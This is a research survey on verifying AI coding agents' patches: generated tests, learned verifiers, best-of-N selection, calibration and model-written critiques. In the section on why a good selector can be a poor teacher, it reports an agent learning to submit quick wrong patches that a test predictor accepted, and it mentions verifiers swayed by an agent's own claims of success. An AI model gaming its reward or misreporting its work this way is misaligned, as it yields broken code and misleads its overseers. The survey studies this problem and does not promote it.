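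3. Ask a model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to write a test from the issue and the patch. Run the test on the unpatched code, and keep it only if it fails because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code. Accept the patch if the test passes and reject it if the test fails.
4. If there is still no verdict, ask Llama-8B to review the patch. It votes five times and may abstain.

The third step worked as intended on a Django issue about the permissions of uploaded files. The generated test saved a temporary file and checked that its permissions were 644. The unpatched code set them to 600, so the test failed for the right reason. The test passed on the patched code, and the process correctly accepted the patch without consulting a reviewer.

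Overall, though, the process did poorly. On 121 of the 122 attempts (a storage error lost one), it rejected 76% of the defective attempts and 66% of the correct ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Even that small gap depends on the process abstaining more often on correct patches. Among the attempts it decided, it rejected 82% of the defective ones and 84% of the correct ones. It did slightly better on Gemini's 59 attempts, rejecting 80% of the defective ones and 67% of the correct ones.

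The first three steps settled only 36 attempts. The other 85 went to the last step, where Llama-8B again read unchecked evidence and produced 19 of the 21 false rejections.

When a generated test failed, the patch was wrong 82% of the time, but when one passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time.

The figures are less impressive given the base rates. About 30% of the attempts that changed any code were correct, so accepting patches at random would have been right about as often as accepting those that passed. Rejecting at random would have been right about 70% of the time, compared with 82% when rejecting on a failing test. The sample is also tiny, since at least 14 of the 36 early verdicts were automatic rejections of attempts with no code changes. That leaves at most 22 for the static checks and generated tests combined.

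A passing test gave almost no evidence that a patch was correct, which is surprising even though the evidence was bound to be weak. One plausible reason is that most of these patches were defective because they left something out. If a patch handles the main case in the issue but misses another, a test written from the same issue may well check only the main case. This happened with another Django issue, where the generated test failed on the unpatched code and passed on the agent's patch, but covered only part of the behaviour that the official tests required.

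Generated tests can also be too strict. The test for a third Django issue checked for behaviour not requested in the issue, so it failed on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of program repair by language models, uses a stricter rule that would have removed this test. It counts a generated test as valid only if the test fails on the buggy program and passes on the developer's fixed version.

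Applying that rule requires the developers' fix, which is available when building training problems from a project's history but not when reviewing a new patch. The rule also doesn't exclude tests that check too little. The incomplete test in the second Django example would have satisfied it, because that test also passed on the developers' fix.

Guo and colleagues tried several ways to get better tests. They reran 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' environments, but this produced no new verdicts because the tests were faulty. Extra software support and a repair loop raised the number of usable verdicts on the Django attempts from 13 to 16 out of 32. They also worried that a model that could see the agent's patch would write a test to suit it, but they found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the reference solution. Tests were worse when the model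 writing them could not see the patch.

### Whether the check bears on the disputed behaviour

Running code helps a judge most when the result differs between right and wrong candidates and the judge couldn't have predicted it. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) found large gains, small gains and losses with the same system in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. The system first asks a model whether a tool would help compare two answers. If so, it checks each answer with a code interpreter and gives the conclusions to the judge, which then chooses between the answers.

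The largest gains came on 310 hard programming problems from the APPS collection. For each problem, the judges compared a correct reference solution with a GPT-4 solution that failed its tests. Without the tool, they preferred the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured code in a style like their own. With the tool, accuracy rose from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 38% to 72% for ArenaHard, a more elaborate judge based on GPT-4o.

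Execution may not explain all of that gain. The code interpreter can write its own tests, run them in several steps and draw a conclusion, and the judge receives only the conclusion. A weak judge therefore also benefits from any reasoning used to choose the tests.

On simple programming problems from HumanEval, the judges based on GPT-4 models already chose correctly more than 97% of the time, so running the code could add little. The tool lowered accuracy by up to 9%, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the extra steps added noise.

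The code tool had mixed results on mathematics. Findeis and colleagues took 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and paired each wrong answer with a correct one. A version of the tool that checked the calculations reached only about 56% accuracy, less than ArenaHard achieved without the tool. On RewardMATH, another set of mathematical problems, the tool beat ArenaHard.

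Word problems are probably hard to verify by running code because the arithmetic is often correct and the mistake is in choosing what to calculate. If a solution multiplies two numbers when it should divide them, a program will confirm that the multiplication is correct but won't detect that it was the wrong operation.

A test result can fail to help for the same reason. Farrag cites *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (2026), in which Zhan and colleagues found that telling two judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their judgements. Research on patch correctness usually concerns patches that pass the available tests but may still be wrong. If all the patches in this study had passed, the statement could not help the judges tell correct patches from incorrect ones.

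In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the official result was a pass for every correct patch and a fail for every defective one. Most evidence falls between these extremes. A faulty program may also get the examples in a task's description right, and results on those examples lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points in Farrag's experiment.

### Who ran the check

An agent's session log often contains test results, but the agent chose the tests and may have run them in a broken environment. In the `isnull` case, the log recorded a failure only because the test never ran. While designing their review process, Guo and colleagues found that an unrelated execution error led the reviewer to reject four out of five correct patches. They therefore let an error trigger automatic rejection only if the patch had caused it.

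An agent's own account can still be useful. When Guo and colleagues deliberately introduced 24 omissions, the agents' reports revealed 19 of them. But a reviewer can rely on such a report only if the agent noticed the problem and reported it honestly.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges that only read the record of an agent's work with judges that could also investigate for themselves. The benchmark has 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks, which involve web research, files and databases, or office software. For the file, database and office tasks, Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the computer in the state the agent had left it.

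F1, scored out of 100, combines the share of a judge's approvals that are right with the share of successful attempts it approves. Access to tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. None of the tasks was a code patch, but the comparison isolates the same difference, between judges that only read about the work and judges that can check it.

The gain depended on how much the record of actions already showed. For GPT-5-mini, it was 31 points on PowerPoint tasks, where a list of mouse clicks gives a poor idea of the finished slide. It was less than 2 points on database tasks, where a list of commands may show most of what changed.

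More opportunities to inspect the environment also helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the model Shi and colleagues used for this test. More reasoning did not consistently help. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3 without its reasoning mode and 77.1 with it, and GPT-5-mini scored lower at high reasoning effort than at medium. This fits the earlier distinction between computation and new facts, because a judge that has not opened a slide cannot find out what is on it by reasoning longer.

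A strong judge without tools can still outperform a weaker one with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the record alone, higher than GPT-5-mini scored with access to the environment.

A judge also has to use its tools. Guo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read files, search the project and run commands while reviewing 60 attempts. It ran fewer than one command per attempt on average and reached a verdict on only about half of them. When it reached a verdict, it was wrong 36% of the time on GPT-5.4's attempts and 11% on Gemini's, compared with 46% and 33% for the step-by-step process on the same samples.

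### Whether the reader uses the result

Some judges get worse when they see the results of running the code. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a website where people compare programs written by two anonymous models, run both and vote for the one they prefer. About 4,700 of these votes make up BigCodeReward, a test for judges. The task is to predict whether people preferred the first program, preferred the second or had no preference. The judge sees either the code alone or the code with its execution results, which may include text output and screenshots.

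Thirteen of the fifteen judges became more accurate overall when they saw the results of running the code. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate judge with execution results, improved from 58.7% to 66.2%. Some of the largest gains were on programs that draw diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from 56.4% to 76.5%, presumably because it is hard to picture a diagram from its source code.

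Both exceptions were versions of InternVL3, a model that reads images as well as text. The larger version fell from 57.3% to 46.8% overall and from 60.0% to 42.9% on web pages, but improved from 50.7% to 54.5% on algorithmic problems, where the output is more often text. The smaller version showed the same pattern. This suggests that the models had trouble with the screenshots but could use execution results in other forms.

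BigCodeReward measures agreement with people's preferences, which may differ from correctness. The voters had watched the programs run, so part of the improvement may come from showing the judge what the voters saw. Even the best judge disagreed with about a third of the votes.

A verifier can also misread test results that are stated plainly. Guo and colleagues investigated why Qwen-2.5-72B kept rejecting correct patches that had passed the official tests. In 173 of the 198 mistaken rejections they examined, the model's explanation contradicted the evidence it quoted. It would include a claim that the official tests had failed, then quote the line that reported a pass. In one example, the model relied on the agent's own commands, which had failed because of problems in the environment.

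Clearer instructions did not fix this. Even when explicitly instructed to treat the official result as decisive, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 40 of the 53 correct patches when given the official results without risk notes, and 45 with the notes. Under the same instructions and without the notes, the smaller Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B rejected 44, although it had done well with the format chosen for it in the main experiment.

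Llama-8B made the same kind of mistake less often, on 10 of the 61 correct patches in the additional sets. All five votes on the PHP patch were to reject it, and one misquoted the evidence, with "failed" in place of "passed". Guo and colleagues trace the error to the issue text, which described at length how the program had failed before the patch. The model apparently mistook that description for the test result.

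Their remedy is to let ordinary software act on a decisive result and to consult a language model only when there is no such result. Training with a test suite already works this way. If a language model judge stood between a reliable test and the reward, it could misread the result, and it would add no information if it only repeated it.

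## Choosing among candidates by tests, learned scores or both

Best-of-$N$ selection is a common way to measure a verifier because it takes much less compute than a training run and changes only the verifier. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, a small model writes eight patches for each issue, and every selection method chooses from the same stored patches. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares reward models for mathematics this way, with 8 to 128 answers per question.

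A verifier's success rate normally falls between those of random choice and a perfect verifier. Selecting candidates at random gives the policy's average success rate. A perfect verifier picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, so its success rate is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which researchers calculate afterwards from the hidden tests. If random choice gives 40% and a perfect verifier would give 65%, a verifier that reaches 50% has closed two-fifths of the gap.

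An early method, *CodeT* (2022), has the language model write tests as well as programs. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. According to *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), CodeT then ranks the groups by how well they do on the tests and how many programs they contain, and takes its answer from the top group.

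Group size matters because some of the tests may be wrong. Suppose eight of twenty programs pass the same 30 tests, while one other program passes 32. CodeT ranks the group of eight higher, on the assumption that correct programs behave alike and wrong ones fail in different ways. This ranking can be wrong when many programs share a mistake.

According to *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025), LEVER (Ni et al., 2023) ranks candidates with a trained verifier, which scores each program based on the user's request, the code and the result of running it. The verifier can therefore learn which results look suspicious for a given request, even if no test specifies the right answer.

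### Two kinds of verifier for patches

Patches are harder to check, because they must run inside a whole project and a new issue has no tests yet. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built one verifier that runs tests and one that only reads, and compared them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench issues. Their coding agent attempted each issue 26 times. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of the issues, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4%.

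The execution-based verifier runs the project's existing tests and gives zero to any patch that passes fewer of them than the best candidate. A model trained to write tests then explores the project and writes about ten tests for the issue. Each remaining patch's score is the number of these new tests it passes.

The execution-free verifier is a language model trained on correct and incorrect attempts. It reads the issue, the record of the agent's session and the final patch, then predicts YES or NO. Its score is

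$$s^{EF} = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}.$$

Choosing among candidates with either verifier did better than a single attempt, but the results levelled off as the number of candidates grew, at 43.7% for the execution-based verifier and 42.8% for the execution-free one.

The tests often failed to separate candidates. If six patches pass all ten tests, they have the same score and the choice among them is arbitrary. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, or failed on the correct patch because of errors in the tests themselves. A few tests, which Jain and colleagues call toxic, accepted incorrect patches and rejected correct ones.

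Better training improves a model's tests, but on most tasks they still accept at least one wrong patch. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures the share of tasks on which a model's tests reject every sampled wrong patch. This share was 25.7% when training examples were chosen by how well their tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones, compared with 13.7% for another selection method. Training on more examples raised it to 31.3%.

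The execution-free verifier's scores rarely tie, but they may depend on things other than whether the patch is correct. When Jain and colleagues trained a version of the verifier that read only the patch, the result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's stated reasoning. In one case, it approved a wrong patch while giving the most attention to passages such as "Great! The fix works."

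The effect appears smaller in their own figures. Removing only the agent's reasoning cost 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500. The rest of the loss came from removing the other parts of the record, including the commands the agent ran and their output. Some of that is real execution evidence, although the agent chose what to run.

### Combining tests with a learned score

Jain and colleagues combined the two verifiers as follows:

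1. Score every candidate with the execution-free verifier and keep the top $n$.
2. Run the project's existing tests on these and keep the patches that pass the most.
3. Run the generated tests on the remaining patches and count how many each one passes.
4. Add the execution-free score to that count and choose the patch with the highest total.

In the last step, the execution-free score can only break ties between patches that pass the same number of tests, because it lies between 0 and 1. A patch that passes seven tests and has an execution-free score of 0.6 gets a total of 7.6, which beats the 6.95 of a patch that passes six tests and has a score of 0.95.

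With 26 candidates, the combination resolved 51.0% of issues. Adding only the project's existing tests to the execution-free verifier gave 47.4%, which accounts for more than half of the gain over that verifier alone. The generated tests added the other 3.6 points. Without the first step, the result was 49.8%, perhaps because more weak patches could then be ranked too highly due to toxic tests.

Adding tests also raised the result more than adding candidates did. With 16 candidates, the result was 47.6%. Five more candidates raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test writer raised it to 49.3%.

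In 2025, 51% was a record for open-weight agents, but scores have since risen a lot. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reaches 74.8% with a 27-billion-parameter open model and no learned verifier. It makes eight attempts, each producing a patch and some tests, and runs each attempt's tests on the others' patches. It still ranked only 12th among 135 public submissions.

Much of the improvement comes from better candidates. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) reran the combined procedure on two agents, with 16 candidates per issue and the same R2E-Gym verifier. It resolved 46.6% of issues with candidates from R2E-Gym's own agent and 58.0% with candidates from the newer DeepSWE-Preview. Selection still misses many correct patches. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports a substantial gap between the patches chosen from 32 candidates and the best ones available.

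Selecting a candidate can also take more tokens than generating all of them. For DeepSWE-Preview, Han and colleagues put verification at about 1,050,000 tokens per issue, compared with 850,000 for generating all 16 candidates. Most of the verification tokens go to the first step, in which a model reads every session record. They replaced that step with a filter that compares the policy's internal activations, already computed during generation, with activations from past successes and failures. This cut verification tokens by 62%, and the agent resolved 60.1% of issues, compared with 59.3% with its usual verifier.

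### Checking a patch against a list of requirements

A verifier can use the project without running the patch. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and write a checklist for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked whether the patch met each item, and the score was the weighted share of items met. GPT-5 did not see the session that produced the patch, so the agent's reasoning could not influence the marking.

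The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved when each method chose from 16 candidates.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Generated tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by another model | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Judge reading the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

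The checklist came first for both policies, though each figure has a standard error of about two points. This doesn't show that reading a patch is better than running it, because the test-based method used only newly written tests. In R2E-Gym, the project's existing tests had supplied more than half of the gain. A simple combination of the checklist and the generated tests also did better than either alone.

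Access to the code made the checklists more specific. For one issue, Claude's checklist specified a particular method in a named class when Claude could explore the project, but only changes to the relevant "code paths" when it could not. Without access to the code, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder.

Some patches passed the official tests but scored poorly on the checklist. One of them stopped a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib by returning an empty bounding box whenever the object that draws the figure was missing. When GPT-5 reviewed the failed checklist items for such patches, it classed 54% as useful, mostly because they identified an unfixed cause or a missed edge case. The other 46% included items that were redundant or required one particular fix. If the checklist supplied the reward in training, such items could cause correct patches to be rejected.

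### Predicting a test result instead of running the test

Running a project's tests requires a working copy of its software environment, which can be hard to build. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces execution with predictions from language models trained on records of real runs. One model predicts the output of the agent's commands, and another predicts a test report for the finished patch, followed by a pass or a fail.

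Sun and colleagues chose among eight candidates by querying the second model three times about each and averaging its verdicts. This raised the share of resolved issues from 55.0% with one candidate to 68.2%. The R2E-Gym verifier reached 59.4% on the same candidates.

That comparison is unfair because the prompt for the predicted test report includes the official tests and the developers' own fix, while the R2E-Gym verifier has neither. The 68.2% therefore shows how well a model can simulate known tests when it is also given the correct fix, and is little evidence of how well it could choose a patch without the tests and the fix.

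Even with this help, the 32-billion-parameter predictor agreed with the real test results only 75% of the time. It approved 77% of correct patches, and 78% of its approvals were right. These figures imply that it also approved about 27% of incorrect patches. The gap $J$ is then about 0.50, so a policy would get half the signal it would get from running the same tests.

Predicted output also made an agent less effective. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of issues when it was given the real output of its commands, but 60.2% when it was given the best model's predictions. But the simulation worked as well as the real environment for producing training examples. A model trained on 5,700 simulated sessions resolved 52.2% of issues, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the same number of real sessions. Simulation also let Sun and colleagues collect tasks from 3,763 projects without building any of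 them.

Predicting which program is correct is least reliable when the wrong ones are nearly right. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained verifiers to pick the one correct program out of two to five solutions to a competitive programming problem. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests, but 66.8% of the time when they passed 70% to 90%. Guessing would give about 32%, and running the tests would give 100%, since those tests define the correct answer.

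When Venkatkrishna and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning length during training from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 88.0% on the easier comparisons and from 54.6% to 66.8% on the harder ones. One would expect this if the model has to work out what the code does without running it. But longer reasoning can't supply missing facts about the environment.

The weakness on near misses could matter more as policies improve, if their remaining mistakes tend to be subtle and cause only a few test failures.

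### Why a good selector can be a poor teacher

Best-of-$N$ selection uses a verifier's scores only to find the top candidate, but reinforcement learning uses all of them. Suppose a group contains two correct candidates and two wrong ones. One verifier gives the correct candidates 0.9 and 0.8, and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1. Another gives the correct ones 0.9 and 0.3, and the wrong ones 0.8 and 0.7. Best-of-$N$ selects the same correct candidate with either verifier.

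Under GRPO, the first verifier's scores average 0.5, so training encourages both correct candidates and discourages both wrong ones. The second verifier's scores average 0.675, so training discourages one of the correct candidates and encourages both wrong ones.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in practice. Two execution-free verifiers improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but a policy trained with the first improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

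Shum and colleagues explain the difference with two further measures. The first, AUC, is the probability that a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong one when both are drawn at random. The two verifiers differed by 0.095 on this measure. The second is calibration: of the attempts that score 0.9, about 90% should be correct. To measure it, they sort the scores into ten bands and compare the average score in each band $B_m$ with the share of attempts that are correct:

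$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The second verifier's calibration error was about three times the first's.

A perfectly calibrated verifier doesn't always give the same average training gradient as true correctness, although they also argue that it does. If 30% of the candidates for every problem are correct, a verifier that gives every candidate 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. GRPO also cancels any error that raises every score in a group equally, even if that error makes calibration much worse.

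A verifier's ability to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem is probably more important. AUC only partly measures this, because Shum and colleagues calculate it over all issues together, so a verifier can score well by recognising easy issues. Their two verifiers differed in AUC and calibration, so we can't tell from the experiment which caused the collapse.

The size of the differences between scores can also matter when the scores are used for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-$N$ selection, but can train a policy less well than a less accurate reward model. For example, scores of 0.51 for correct answers and 0.50 for wrong ones are enough for perfect selection, but such small differences would change the policy very slowly in training without GRPO's division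 by the standard deviation.

Shum and colleagues trained their final verifier, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts labelled with real test results. Choosing among 32 candidates, it raised the share of issues resolved by Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. But some verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts chose worse patches when given more candidates, like the shallow verifier in Reddy M and Karmakar's testbed.

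In reinforcement learning, the reward combines test results with SWE-RM's score, which is between 0 and 1. An attempt that resolves the issue gets 1 plus the score, one that fails gets the score alone, and an unfinished one gets the score minus 0.5. A failed attempt can't earn more than a successful one. When every attempt at an issue fails, the scores still differ, so the policy gets a signal where tests alone would give none. That signal is useful only if SWE-RM scores better failures higher than worse ones.

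The policy trained with this combined reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt, versus 51.8% for the policy trained on test results alone. It also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks. Training on SWE-RM's score alone produced faster early progress but weaker later results, and the resulting policy was about level with the tests-only policy on those four benchmarks. A policy trained with a poorly calibrated verifier, which also had a lower AUC, scored 8 to 15 points below the tests-only policy on the same four.

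In selection experiments, the candidates are fixed before the verifier scores them, so the policy cannot learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates, as it can in training. Neither Raghavendra and colleagues nor Venkatkrishna and colleagues used their verifiers to train a policy. Sun and colleagues did, and in one run they used a version of their test predictor that output its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent's sessions became much shorter as it learned to submit quick, wrong patches that the predictor accepted.

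## Judges with and without a written critique

The first experiments on model-written critiques tested whether the critiques helped people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise short summaries that each answered a question about a passage. They asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Labellers who saw up to eight critiques from the model listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked without critiques.

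Labellers might list more flaws with critiques only because they accept whatever a model suggests. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some labellers write misleading summaries, hiding a flaw in each, and then check whether other labellers' lists included it. The lists included the flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the longer lists were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

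Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect a flaw without being able to state it. They trained the same model to predict whether a summary had any flaws, then chose between two summaries using either its predictions or its critiques, with a person deciding which critique had found the more serious flaw. Using the predictions led to better summaries, and larger models did not narrow the difference. The same was true of a logic task, but critiques did better than predictions on addition and reading comprehension.

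A score can contain information that a critique leaves out, though not necessarily about a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised the writing style of labellers whose summaries tended to be worse. A score that depends on style would be a risky reward, because a policy could raise its score by changing its style without fixing any flaws.

### Critiques of code for human reviewers

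*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to Python code written by ChatGPT. The critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that quoted parts of a program and commented on each. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the folder `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name would also pass.

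Most of CriticGPT's training data came from programs written by ChatGPT into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, which was easier because they knew where the bug was. A reward model trained on these rankings supplied the reward for CriticGPT. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

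McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were errors ChatGPT had made and a contractor had noticed. Other contractors wrote critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80% on inserted ones. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the contractors' shorter reviews, and the next largest part to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries.

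CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist, and more trivial complaints, than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

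A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer problems but include more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their critiques were more complete than those written by people working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. At a similar level of completeness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

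CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The comparison overstates how much the critique helped the reader, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. But it does show that a critic can direct people to ratings worth rechecking.

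McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved judgements. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

### A weaker judge and a stronger critic

Elasky and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model weaker than the one it judged. The stronger model answers a problem and then, as the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why. The weaker model sees the whole problem and the answer, so the critic has no hidden facts to reveal, and decides whether the answer is correct. The critic can agree with the answer, unlike a debater who must take the opposing side.

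They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each judge assessed the same answers under four conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer and its author's defence of it
- the answer and one critique
- the answer and a debate between the author and the critic

The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for approvals, described earlier, and the F1 score for rejections. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because its F1 score for rejections is zero.

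The table shows changes in macro-F1, in points out of 100, and the change in the gap $J$, which Elasky and colleagues don't report but which can be calculated from their figures. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, among the reviewed transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Critic and judge | Task | Debate compared with author's defence | One critique compared with answer alone | Change in $J$ from one critique | Judge did its own check, answer alone → with critique |
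|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | +37 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | +33 | 78% → 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | +25 | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | −4 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | +4 | 61% → 25% |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate gained 7 to 16 points over the author's defence in three of the five pairings. The low end of that range comes from repeating the first pairing with simpler instructions for the judge. A single critique added 14 to 18.5 points compared with showing the judge only the answer. In the other two pairings, no change was clearly different from zero, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

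The further arguments in a debate had no measurable effect. In the three pairings that benefited, judges' verdicts after a full debate matched their verdicts after one critique 94% to 99% of the time. Having a second author defend a second answer was also less useful than having a critic. On the programming problems, it made no clear difference to one judge and made the other worse.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Replacing the author's defence with debate raised the F1 score for rejections by 21 to 25 points in the three successful pairings, and the F1 score for approvals by 4 to 7. The Opus judge is a partial exception, as its rejections became more reliable mainly because it rejected fewer correct answers. When it saw only the answer, it rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself. One critique raised its approval rate by 33 points for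 correct answers and by 9 points for wrong ones. For the larger Qwen pairing, by contrast, the approval rate fell by 35 points for wrong answers and barely changed for correct ones.

### When a critique helps the judge

In the three successful pairings, the critic was more accurate than the unaided judge, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings.

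In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them. Two critics were still unsuccessful because they were no better at checking than their judges.

The evidence that critiques help because the critic is more accurate than the judge is stronger than the evidence that they help because the judge checks them. A judge gains little from a critic that is no more accurate than itself, whether or not it checks the critique. The critic was more accurate in exactly the pairings where the judge checked the critique, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge accepts everything a more accurate critic says. In the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 with a critique was within 3 points of the critic's own, so they would have scored about the same by copying its verdicts. The transcripts suggest that they did more than copy. Checking should matter most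 when a critic is wrong or has learned to mislead, but these critics were not trained against the judge.

A further experiment supports the idea that the critic's accuracy limits how well a judge performs with a critique. Elasky and colleagues gave the answers and critiques from the first Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that wrote the critiques. Its macro-F1 on answers alone was 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the original judge. With a critique, both judges scored 0.85, so the critique added 4.6 points for the stronger judge and 18.5 for the original.

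Simplifying the original judge's instructions had a similar effect. The judge had been told to distrust the author's defence and construct its own check, and in some cases it had invented counterexamples with arithmetic mistakes. Without those instructions, it scored 0.75 on answers alone and still scored 0.85 with a critique. Part of the original gain from adding a critique therefore came from compensating for a poor prompt.

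Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, especially because the models differed between the puzzles and the programming problems. Someone choosing a reward for training can test the critic and the unaided judge on answers whose correctness is known. If the critic is no better, a critique is unlikely to be worth generating.

### Reward models that read or write critiques

A trained reward model can use a critique too. The usual kind learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training raises the probability it gives to the human choice,

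$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The model has to go straight from the answer to a score. With a critique $z$, the score becomes $r(x,y,z)$, so the model can use problems already described in words.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Ye and colleagues (2024) that adds a critique from an existing language model to each answer before the reward model scores it. The reward model never learns to write critiques. Yu and colleagues object that such methods typically depend on a stronger model for good critiques, and the best models have no stronger model to learn from.

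Their alternative, Critic-RM, learns from its own critiques:

1. A language model writes several critiques of each answer and gives a score with each one.
2. A filter keeps the critiques whose scores agree with the human preference.
3. The model summarises or ranks the remaining critiques to improve their quality.
4. Training teaches one model both to write critiques and to score answers, with the emphasis moving gradually from writing to scoring.

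Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM predicted preferences 3.7% to 7.3% more accurately than standard reward models and prompted judges. Its critiques also improved accuracy by 2.5% to 3.2% when models used them to correct faulty reasoning.

The filter checks the score, not the reasons for it, so a critique that marks down the worse answer for a flaw it doesn't have can still pass. Random scores would agree with the human choice about half the time, ignoring ties. The gain in correcting reasoning is therefore important evidence that the critiques contain something useful, since a model can't repair an answer from a score alone.

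### Asking a reviewer to explain its verdict

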